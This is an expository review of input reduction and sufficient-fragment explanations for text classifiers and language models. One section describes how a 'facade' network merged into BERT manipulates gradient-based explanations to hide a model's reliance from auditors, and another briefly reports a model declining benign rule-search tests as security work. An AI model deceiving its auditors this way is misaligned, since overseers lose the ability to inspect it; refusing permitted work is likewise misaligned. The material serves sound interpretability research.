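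Subsets from one network were usually insufficient for the other, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the two based their decisions on different evidence. But the test is strict, because a minimal subset normally scores just above the threshold of 0.85. A second network could respond almost as strongly to the same words and still fail with a score of 0.83. The SNLI fragments from 2018 transferred much better, but in that test the second model only had to choose the same label out of three.

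In 994 reviews, people had marked the sentences about each aspect. Given only the sentences about aroma, the recurrent network often predicted a much lower rating than it had for the full review. The sufficient subsets lay inside the marked sentences more often in reviews where those sentences preserved the rating (correlation 0.49). Comparing the subsets with the marked sentences could therefore help a developer find reviews in which the network used text that a person would consider irrelevant.

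DNA offers a better check, because biologists have already catalogued the short patterns that many proteins bind to. Carter and colleagues trained 422 convolutional networks, each to predict whether a given protein would bind to a sequence of 101 DNA letters. The sufficient subsets matched the catalogued patterns more closely than fragments from the other explanation methods did. For one protein, the two most frequent subsets were GCTGAGTCAT and ATGACTCAGC, which are the same site read from opposite strands. The search did not require the letters to be adjacent, so the patterns were compact only because of how the networks responded.

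### From a fragment to a suspected shortcut

Haraguchi and colleagues automated the step from a single fragment to a general claim about a model. They studied two RoBERTa models with three labels each, one trained on MultiNLI for natural language inference and the other classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

Their program reduces 1,000 randomly chosen texts from the model's original dataset. It ranks the words once, using integrated gradients, and masks them from the least important upwards until the label changes. Each reduced input then becomes a candidate rule of the form "if the text contains these words, predict this label". A rule counts as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

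- **Generality:** when texts from a different source contain the words, the model gives them the label more than 50% of the time.
- **Success on familiar data:** when texts from the original dataset contain the words and the model gives them the label, it is right more than 70% of the time.
- **Failure on unfamiliar data:** on texts from the different source that contain the words, the model's F1 score is at least 5 points lower than on that source as a whole.

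The unfamiliar data for the inference model came from ANLI, a dataset designed to be harder than MultiNLI. For the sentiment model it came from Amazon product reviews. The program discarded any rule whose words appeared in fewer than 100 of the unfamiliar texts. These are some of the rules it found:

| Words | Label | Generality | Correct on familiar data | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
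| "not" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis | Neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "is" and "always" in the hypothesis | Neutral | 60.8% | 96.6% | −5.2 |
| "worst" | Negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" | Positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

Most of the words in the inference rules came from the hypothesis, and many were negations, which matches the annotation artefacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in such datasets. The rules for "soon" and "is always" were new. The program doesn't use a list of suspicious words, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

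It can also flag words a person would consider good evidence, such as "Excellent". Haraguchi and colleagues argue that it should, because a word can be relevant without being enough on its own. Neutral Amazon reviews often combine praise with complaints, as when a customer hates the wrapping but likes the product, and a model that responds to only the praise or only the complaints will get such reviews wrong.

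But F1 can also fall because of how it is averaged. Suppose 100 reviews contain "worst", of which 96 are negative, 2 neutral and 2 positive, and the model labels all of them negative. It is right 96% of the time, but if F1 is an equal average over the three labels, the score is only about 33, because the model gets zero for both neutral and positive. The sentiment model's F1 was 60.3 on all the Amazon reviews but 34.9 on those containing "worst", close to the score in this example. With that kind of average, a rule could look harmful because its words are strongly tied to one label.

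The generality condition has a different weakness, because it only counts how often the words and the label occur together. A review that contains "worst" usually contains other complaints, and the model may be responding to those. Replacing "worst" in these reviews and checking whether the label changes would help show whether the model is responding to that word or to the other complaints. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for validating the shortcuts they find.

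### Sentiment targets and identity terms

Reduced inputs can also suggest what additional training has changed. Rietzler and colleagues compared a standard BERT model with one further trained to fill in masked words in 10 million sentences from restaurant reviews. They then trained both to classify the sentiment towards a target, such as a dish or the staff. The additional training raised average accuracy on restaurant reviews from 84.92% to 87.14%.

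For the sentence "The staff should be a bit more friendly", the standard model wrongly predicted "positive", and reduction left only "friendly" and the protected target, "staff". The adapted model correctly predicted "negative", and reduction left "should" instead of "friendly". Rietzler and colleagues suggest that "should be" is common in reviews, so the adapted model had learned from its extra training how people use the phrase to criticise.

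Reduction also gave a clue to one of the adapted model's remaining errors. In the sentence "My friend had a burger and I had these wonderful blueberry pancakes", the target was the burger. The model predicted "positive", and reduction kept the word "wonderful", which suggests that the model applied the praise for the pancakes to the burger. But the paper discusses only 11 hand-picked sentences, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is.

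For hate speech, the words of most interest are often the names of groups. Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, some with narrow "hate speech" labels and others with broader "abusive" labels. They measured the necessity and sufficiency of identity terms in explicitly hateful sentences about women and Muslims. The sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of test cases that target specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers.

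High sufficiency would indicate that a model is oversensitive to identity terms. Low necessity would indicate that a model relies too little on the identity term and too much on the surrounding words, so it might flag "I hate oranges" as hate speech. Both models would correctly flag "I hate women", so a test set of only hateful sentences would not distinguish them.

Input reduction is better at finding oversensitivity to identity terms than at finding a model that ignores the target. If "I hate women" shrinks to "women", the identity term alone was enough for the model to predict hate speech. If it shrinks to "hate", the model may predict hate speech without any target group, or either word alone may be enough. Deleting "women" from the full sentence would help to tell which. An oversensitive model may need more harmless sentences about women in its training data, while a model that ignores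 the target may need more angry sentences about things like oranges.

### Solving arithmetic problems without most of the words

In *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, Newcomb and Kalita (2022) applied input reduction to a recurrent network that turns a school arithmetic problem into an equation. The network produces the equation one symbol at a time, so this is not strictly classification, but the choice of equations is still quite limited because 73% of the problems need only one operation. The dataset replaces the numbers in each problem with placeholders such as "number0" and "number1".

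The program deleted words until the network gave a wrong answer, so it reduced only problems that the network had solved. The median share of words removed was 68.1%. One problem lost 22 words and became "his number0 each his number1 many", which the network still solved with 99% confidence.

Newcomb and Kalita say this fragment has little or no information about the equation, but it contains "each", which they elsewhere suggest may signal multiplication or division. Two numbers and one operation allow only six calculations: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, so a single cue word can rule out most of the alternatives.

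With only the placeholders and no words, the network's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 12.2%. With just the nouns and verbs removed, it still solved 55.3% of the problems. The network clearly used the wording, but it could solve many problems without the words for what the people in the story had done.

The network's confidence was a poor guide to which words mattered. In one problem, Emily collects some cards and gets more from her father, while Bruce has some apples. The network's confidence was 0.999997 on the full problem and 0.999993 after 11 deletions, so differences of a few millionths determined which word was deleted next. The last fragment with a correct answer was "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." Deleting "Bruce" made the answer wrong, but confidence was still 0.944.

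Newcomb and Kalita accept that confidence this high on nearly every input, including those the network gets wrong, makes their result less credible. The finding that most words were dispensable still holds, because a poor ranking tends to leave longer fragments and a better one could probably have removed even more. Which words remained is much less informative, because a slightly different ranking might have kept others.

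### Essay scores with a quarter of the words missing

Ignoring missing words is plainly a fault in an automatic essay scorer, because examiners mark essays partly on grammar and organisation. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three scoring models on student essays written for eight assignments. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the score, then deleted words in order, starting with those that contributed least.

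The effect of deleting words from the essays was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's scores with a human examiner's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The BERT model's average kappa on full essays was 0.74. With one word in four deleted, its kappa was still at least 95% of the original. The other two models stayed above that level with even more words deleted.

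Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of essays, so it can stay nearly constant while individual scores change, if some move closer to the examiner's mark and others move away. Input reduction would instead delete words from each essay until that essay's score changed. The result for BERT therefore doesn't show that a typical essay could lose a quarter of its words and keep the same score.

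The evidence is more direct for one of the other models, a memory network that compares each essay with stored examples. Singla and colleagues deleted 40% of the words and changed the scores by less than 1%. When an earlier study deleted a similar number of words from essays scored by the same model, the scores dropped by 20%. The choice of which words to delete therefore made a large difference, as it does in input reduction.

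An essay can still make some sense after losing that many words. One that had lost 40% of its words still contained the sentence "A time that I was patient was last year at cheer competition." A human examiner might also give such a passage some credit, so the problem is how little the score changes.

With the same models, adding three words to a 350-word essay could also change its score by 50%. Singla and colleagues link this to words that often occurred in training essays with a particular score. A model that relies on a few words can have both problems, because removing other words has little effect on its output, while adding an influential word has a large one.

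### When the classifier is a prompt

Developers can now classify text by prompting a large language model instead of training a model for each task. The prompt contains an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?", perhaps a few labelled examples, and the review itself. A user can apply input reduction to this kind of classifier, but has to decide which part of the prompt to shorten and what counts as the same prediction.

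Suppose the review in the prompt is "The acting is superb". Reducing only the review, to "superb", is closest to ordinary input reduction because it tests which words of the text are enough for the label. Reducing only the instruction, to "positive negative", tests how much wording the model needs to recognise the task. Reducing the labelled examples tests which parts of them are needed. If the program can delete words from any part, it may remove the instruction early and leave a longer review, or do the reverse, so the length of the final prompt would be hard to interpret.

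A language model can also give an answer that is not one of the labels, such as that there is nothing to classify when the whole review has been deleted. The user should probably count this as a changed prediction. It is also a sensible response that an ordinary sentiment classifier cannot give.

Answers to multiple-choice questions are easier to compare because the model has to choose a letter. The program can shorten the question and leave the options unchanged. As with the empty SQuAD questions, the user should first check what the model chooses when it is given only the options, since they may be enough to produce the same answer.

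When a model answers immediately with a label and the service provides the probability of each possible label, the user can compare them, and the procedure works much as before. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the label depends on that reasoning, which may be different each time, so the user has to sample several answers and estimate how often each label appears.

The program can stop too soon if it relies on a single sample at each step. Suppose 20 words are unnecessary and the model gives the original label 95% of the time after each deletion. The chance of getting that label 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the program would stop early in almost two thirds of its runs. Using the majority label from five samples would reduce the chance of an early stop to about 2%, but would require five times as many model runs.

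Sampling can also make an inadequate fragment look sufficient. A fragment that produces the original label only 30% of the time has a 30% chance of passing a single test, and a search that tries ten such fragments has a 97% chance of accepting at least one. The user can guard against this by retesting the final fragment with new samples.

### Prompts that work better with words missing

Several recent papers have found that deleting parts of a prompt can preserve or improve a language model's accuracy. Most of this work aims to improve results or reduce computation, not to explain individual answers.

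*DiffuMask* (2026) uses a diffusion language model to choose which tokens to remove from a prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the shortened prompts raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B by 3.4%, but some other models did slightly worse than with the full prompts. The removed words had about the same mix of grammatical types as the original prompts, so the method was not just dropping articles and conjunctions. This may help explain why the results differ from those of Adeyemi and colleagues, who removed whole classes of words and saw accuracy fall.

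Examples in a prompt can also contain more than a model needs. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning them can improve performance, often beyond that of RLPrompt, a method that searches for effective prompts token by token. The pruned prompts can look unnatural to people. The improvement includes tasks where the model writes text as well as those where it chooses a label. One measure of the written output multiplies separate scores for content, style and fluency.

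A third method removes tokens that seem to interfere with reasoning. *Less Noise, More Voice* (2026) applies it while training models on reasoning problems, and reports better average results than removing the same share of tokens at random or removing those with the smallest gradients. The deleted tokens were mostly formatting symbols, stock words such as "Let" and "Given", and irrelevant names. The original and shortened prompts scored above 0.98 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

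The paper also argues that the accuracy gains prove the shortened prompts kept their meaning. Input reduction gives reason to doubt this, because a model can still answer correctly after the meaning is gone, as it did when the Tesla question was cut to "did". The similarity score and the list of deleted tokens are better evidence.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for deciding whether a model's predictions have stayed the same. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) explains why in a study of models that answer questions about images, where pruning removes parts of the image representation. Accuracy after pruning depends on two kinds of change:

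accuracy after = accuracy before − share that became wrong + share that became right

A pruned prompt that keeps a model's accuracy is not necessarily a sufficient subset for each answer, because individual answers can change. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and pruning changes 10% of its answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but at least a fifth of its answers have changed. In one example from the paper, pruning removed the part of an image that had led the model to misread a stop sign, and the model then gave the correct answer, "4-way". This improves accuracy, but input reduction would count it as a failure to preserve the prediction.

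### Can a model predict the effect of a deletion?

Every deletion in input reduction requires running the model again. A language model that could predict the result would provide an explanation with less computation, and users could ask for it in ordinary language. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this with one kind of deletion, using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" added to the end. The hint changed the answer of their target model, Qwen3-8B, on about half the questions.

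They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer, and what the answer would be without it. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. They also prompted an untrained copy of Qwen.

| Model making the prediction | Both parts correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
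| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

The untrained copy predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it missed most of the cases where the hint had determined the answer. Training on real deletions corrected much of this. A model's unprompted account of which words mattered is poor evidence unless someone has tested it.

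Li, Guo and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. Some of the advantage may have a simpler explanation: the trained copy can predict the answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. It shares the target's knowledge and mistakes, so it will often choose the same option. Llama has different knowledge and has to learn where Qwen goes wrong. This would still make a model a useful predictor of its own answers, but it wouldn't require the model to inspect how it used the hint.

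The experiment also removed one complete hint from a known position, whereas input reduction removes arbitrary words one after another, and an error at any step can spoil the result. If a predictor were right 83.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten predictions in a row right only about 16% of the time. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking such predictions with experiments when the stakes are high. For input reduction, running the classifier once on the proposed fragment would show whether the label stays the same.

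### Teaching a model to search for a minimal reason

Language models can also run the search themselves. In *Procedure without Judgment*, their task was to find an abductive explanation of a decision, which is a minimal set of features that guarantees it. The decisions came from a set of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and whether the message contains passwords or other credentials. One rule blocks requests to send credentials to certain public destinations through an outgoing channel such as email.

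The researchers gave the models a request and the decision, but not the rules. The models had 30 turns to change features and get the new decision, or to use an exact checker to test whether a proposed set of features was sufficient. The researchers ran 120 such tests with several commercial models, then repeated them with an extra sentence telling the model to drop unnecessary features.

| Model | Exact minimal set | With the extra sentence |
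|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% |

Haiku and Flash-Lite often included one feature too many, and the extra sentence helped correct this. Sonnet scored low mainly because it wrote prose instead of the required command in 55 of the 120 tests, and the program recorded those as empty answers. With the extra sentence, it was right 94% of the time when it did give an answer. Claude Opus 5 declined most of the tests, apparently because they resembled security work. It answered the remaining 21 correctly, but those were easier cases.

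The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on 2,000 examples of the deletion algorithm, which uses the checker to test the removal of each feature in turn. On new requests under the same rules, the trained model found an exact minimal set 92% of the time. Another copy, trained on 148 correct solutions by Opus and Sonnet, did so 53% of the time. A copy trained on 148 examples of the algorithm also did better than the one trained on Opus and Sonnet's solutions, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the difference.

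The skill did not transfer well to other rules. On three public rule sets it had not seen, the model trained on 2,000 examples returned a sufficient set 94% of the time, but the set was minimal only 48% of the time. Haiku, with the extra sentence, was right in all 47 of these tests. The small models trained on the algorithm had mostly learned a fixed routine of about ten checks, which they used even when a request had only three features.

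The results show that finding a sufficient set of features is easier to learn than making it minimal. These models were searching for explanations of a rule-based program, and the features were facts about a request rather than words in a text, so the results don't show how short a text could become before Haiku or Sonnet changed its own classification.

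## Does a sufficient fragment show what the model relied on?

If a classifier gives "superb" alone the same label as the whole review, then "superb" is sufficient for that label. But people who ask for an explanation usually want to know which words determined the label when the classifier had the whole review. An explanation is faithful if it identifies those words accurately, and researchers often treat sufficiency as a sign of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, does this, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) treats sufficiency as a key metric for understanding models.

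This inference can fail in at least four ways. Each has a check that takes little computation.

| What may have happened | Check | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Other words would also have been enough | Flipping test: delete the fragment's words from the full text, together and one at a time | One for the fragment and one per word |
| The label needs no words at all | Run the model on an empty text | One |
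| The fragment leaves out evidence against the label | Keep the scores from the full deletion path | None |
| The model handles short texts differently | Remove the other words in a second way | One per replacement text |

### Four cases with known rules

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) wrote small models as explicit rules, so anyone can see how they reach their scores. Several score beer reviews from −1 to 1. "Amazing" is worth 1, "good" and "refreshing" 0.6, and "bad" −0.6. Each of these words applies to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell". If several positive words apply to one aspect, only the strongest counts.

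One model scores only taste and gives the review "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. It would also give 0.6 to "Tastes good" or "Tastes refreshing" alone, but input reduction returns only one of these pairs. If it returns "Tastes good", deleting both words from the review changes the score to neutral, because "refreshing" no longer has an aspect word to apply to. But "good" isn't essential, since deleting it alone leaves the score at 0.6, so the flipping test should also delete the words one at a time. The SIS procedure would also miss the second pair, because both pairs contain "Tastes".

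Default labels are common when a classifier looks for something unusual, such as personal attacks in online comments. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) measures the problem with the "null difference", the model's output on the full text minus its output on an empty one. Suppose a model's confidence in "no attack" is 0.98 for a full comment, 0.97 for a selected fragment and 0.96 for an empty text. The fragment loses only 0.01, but the null difference is 0.02, so the fragment accounts for half of what the full comment added. On a dataset of this kind, the paper found that the words people had marked in harmless comments were barely more informative than no words at all. A single leftover word can be more misleading than an empty reduced input, like many of those from SQuAD, because it is easier to mistake for the model's reason.

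Another of the rule-based models adds up the scores for all aspects and caps the total at 1. It gives a score of 1 to "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", because smell and taste cancel out. The minimal fragment is "amazing appearance", so a reader would not learn that the model had counted "bad taste" against the beer. In the earlier worked example, the deletion path revealed evidence against the prediction, because confidence jumped when "drags" was deleted. Here the cap prevents a jump, since the program can delete "bad" and then "good" while the score stays at 1.

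A user can still detect the cancellation from the importance scores of the remaining words. Deleting "good" would lower the total to 0.4 before the program deletes "bad", but would make no difference afterwards. A neural classifier can behave similarly when its confidence is already close to 1, so a user should save every word's score at each step, along with the model's confidence.

The last case is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The taste score depends on the first "amazing". Deleting both that word and "smell" leaves the second "amazing" nearest to "Tastes", so the score stays the same. The fragment is sufficient even though its "amazing" had no effect on the taste score in the full review. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them would reveal this. In "Tastes odd. The appearance is also amazing", the remaining "amazing" applies to appearance, and the taste score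 is neutral. With a neural network, agreement between two ways of removing words is weaker evidence, because both inputs may be unfamiliar to the model.

### Shapley values and minimal fragments

Camburu and colleagues compare minimal sufficient subsets with Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the text's words.

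Another of their models has four rules. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" therefore gets 0.7. Only two of its words can affect the score, so there are two orders to consider:

| Order | Added by "nice" | Added by "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "nice" first | 0.7 | 0 |
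| "good" first | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The minimal sufficient subset is "nice" alone. It identifies the rule that produced this score, but a reader who saw only the subset wouldn't know that "good" matters to this model at all. The Shapley values also give credit to "good", which would have supported a score of 0.6 if "nice" had been missing, but they don't show whether the model needed both words. Both explanations are accurate, and Camburu and colleagues suggest that using them together may give a better understanding.

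Their subsets must preserve nearly the same score, whereas input reduction preserves only the label. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9, their subset is "very good". If every score above 0.5 counts as positive, input reduction would also delete "very", which was part of the rule that set the score, and return only "good".

Shapley values can mislead too. For the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the score from a model that rates only smell depends on "peculiar". The minimal subset, "peculiar smell", is right, but the Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", because the model applies "horrible" to the smell whenever "Tastes" is missing. Shapley values do better for the review with two uses of "amazing". The one that determined the taste score has a value of 0.42, and the other has 0.08.

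Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical for most texts, since even 20 words have more than a million subsets. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample.

### Hiding the reasons from an auditor

The rule-based models show how a search can mislead without anyone intending it. If the search uses gradients, a developer can also make it mislead on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, considered an organisation that wants to hide what its model relies on from outside auditors.

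Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three tasks and trained a smaller "facade" network to add to it. The facade gives every label about the same score, so it hardly affects the combined prediction. But its output has very steep slopes at stop words, and these dominate the gradients of the combined model. This is possible because real words occupy scattered points in embedding space, so a network can give similar outputs at those points and still change sharply between them. They merged the two networks layer by layer, so that the result ran on the standard code for a larger BERT model.

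The next table compares the original and merged models when the program considered one deletion at a time. The last column shows exact-match accuracy for question answering and ordinary accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Share of stop words in reduced inputs | Reduced inputs with only stop words | Accuracy on full inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21.7% → 61.5% | 4.8% → 28.3% | 92.7% → 92.2% |
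| Inference | 16.0% → 63.1% | 2.7% → 33.9% | 90.7% → 90.4% |
| Question answering | 24.2% → 28.1% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 77.0% → 73.4% |

The merged models gave the same prediction as the originals on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples. An auditor using gradient-based reduction would have seen mostly stop words, even though the model behaved almost exactly as before. On question answering, the manipulation had little effect on the fragments and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Beam search with a beam size of three gave similar results on all three tasks.

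These stop-word fragments were sufficient, because the program ran the merged model on every shortened text. The misleading gradients only changed which sufficient fragment the program found. Since the facade adds so little to the output, the original models may well keep their labels on many of the same fragments, so checking that a fragment is sufficient would not have revealed the manipulation. An empty-input test might have shown that the model predicts some of the labels without any words, especially in the sentiment task, which has only two labels.

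Computing a word's importance by actually deleting it should avoid most of the problem, because it uses the model's outputs, not its gradients. If the original and merged models gave identical probabilities for every shortened text, exact deletion would remove the same words in the same order for both. Wang and colleagues make the same point about LIME and Anchors, but they did not run input reduction with exact scores. Also, the 99% and 98% agreement figures are for labels on complete examples, whereas the order of deletion depends on small differences in confidence on fragments.

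A developer could fool exact deletion by training a model to recognise fragments and give harmless-looking responses to them. Other researchers have already fooled LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, since it is unclear whether one model could fool them all.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with very few female surgeons or male physicians. In the original model's gradient scores, gender pronouns were 15.2% more important than the average word. After the manipulation, they were 55.9% less important. Integrated gradients still put them 53.9% above average, so an auditor who compared the two methods would have had reason to investigate.

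### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) devised a way to test explanations of neural networks when the right explanation is known. They inserted invented tokens into some of the training texts and used those tokens to set the labels. In the simplest version, a text with the token "#0" had label 0 and a text with "#1" had label 1. In another, both tokens were present and their order determined the label. In a third, a token determined the label only if another special token was also in the text.

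The additional texts enlarged each dataset by 20%. Bastings and colleagues found that models trained on the enlarged data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, and a good explanation should rank them first.

Feng and colleagues used a type of score that multiplies embedding by gradient. With BERT, this score found 29% to 59% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and shortcut. With a recurrent network, it found every single-token shortcut but only 35% to 92% of the tokens in the more complex ones, which fits the earlier evidence that the estimate works better for recurrent networks than for BERT. The size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, did much better on BERT, finding at least 99% of the planted tokens in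 seven of the nine combinations and 87% in the worst. But it did poorly on most of the recurrent network's shortcuts, so no single score was reliable for both models.

Bastings and colleagues tested importance scores rather than input reduction, but the same protocol would work for reduction if the tester allowed for default labels. Suppose a model gives label 0 to an empty text. A review with "#0" gets label 0 because of that token, but the program could delete the whole review, including the token, without changing the label. Even a perfect word ranking would then seem to fail on half the test. Requiring the fragment to preserve most of the model's confidence would help, because "#0" might raise that confidence from 0.55 to 0.99.

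Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find because they determine the label completely, while a real classifier may combine weak evidence from many words. A method that misses planted tokens is unreliable for finding shortcuts of this kind, but a method that finds them may still fail on an ordinary review.

### Is a nonsensical fragment a failed explanation?

Feng et al. and Carter et al. both accept that neural networks can behave strangely, but they interpret unreadable fragments differently. Feng et al. describe reduced inputs as closer to adversarial examples than to explanations of the original prediction, and they treat "did" as a symptom of the model's overconfidence. Carter et al. argue that a learned model may behave counterintuitively, so an explanation that seems unreasonable can still describe its decision process faithfully. If so, rejecting a fragment because it looks odd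 would hide behaviour that a developer needs to see.

Asking the model new, complete questions about the same passage is a better test of what it relied on than whether people can read the fragment. For example, "When did Astor invest in Tesla's lighting system?" contains "did", but the correct answer is 1899. If the model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", it is not using most of the question, which fits Carter and colleagues' interpretation. If it answers "1899", other words matter, and "did" explains only what happens when the question is one word long. Another useful test is to reword the original question without "did", for example as "How was Astor's money spent by Tesla?" If the answer stays the same, the model doesn't need "did" in a full question.

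Because these are ordinary questions, the model's response can't be an accident of unfamiliar input. A single rewording could still mislead, so a developer should try several. Longpre and colleagues suggest that fragments carry useful signals people can't interpret. Testing reworded questions would also show whether the model uses such a signal in full questions, though only accuracy on new data could show whether the signal is useful.

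Balkır and colleagues found evidence that sufficiency can predict behaviour on complete texts. In five of their six hate-speech classifiers, "Muslims" had high sufficiency, while "women" scored much lower. For each group, classifiers with higher sufficiency scores made more errors on harmless sentences that mentioned that group. These scores are averages over many sentences, so they are stronger evidence about the classifier than one reduced input.

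Readable fragments need testing as well. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish what caused a model's decision from the reasoning that people attribute to it when they see highlighted words, and argue that an explanation should get both right. Most readers who see "sleeping" as the explanation for a contradiction will assume that the model compared it with the premise, but the fragment alone can't show that. Readers are more likely to question an odd fragment like "did" than a sensible one, which can lead them to credit the model with reasoning it did not do.

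### Do explanations help people predict a model?

If a fragment shows how a model works, people who see it should become better at predicting what the model will do. The 2018 crowd workers' task was instead to answer the reduced questions themselves.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods by asking 32 students who had taken computer science or statistics courses to predict a model's output. One of the methods was Anchors, whose rules resemble reduced inputs. In one version of the test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions on the new inputs. In the other version, they predicted how the model would respond to edited texts.

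On film reviews, the students averaged 62.67% accuracy before seeing any explanations. Anchors raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.43 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11. None of the five methods clearly helped with text, although LIME added 11.25 points on a table of personal records used to predict income. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

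This result is less favourable to anchors than the earlier study's, in which anchors improved people's predictions. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so students could not score well by giving each input's correct label. They also required students to answer for every input, including those to which no anchor applied.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with 30 crowd workers. Each worker saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and guessed the model's output on the other 20. The explanations did not clearly help, but the workers were split among three types of explanation, so the study could have detected only a large effect. The paper suggests letting people query the model with their own inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) uses a similar test, in which people edit the inputs, and measures how far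 the edits reduce the model's confidence and how often they flip its prediction. This format would suit reduced inputs well, because a person who sees "superb" could write new reviews containing the word and check whether the label stays the same.

Researchers can also ask a language model to simulate the user, which is faster than recruiting people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated users can bypass the explanations, because a language model can often classify a text itself and will then match the classifier wherever both are right. One set of instructions in the study tells the simulator to reproduce another classifier's label even when its own label would be different. Texts that the classifier got wrong are especially useful for this test, because a simulator that ignores the explanation and gives the right label will fail on them.
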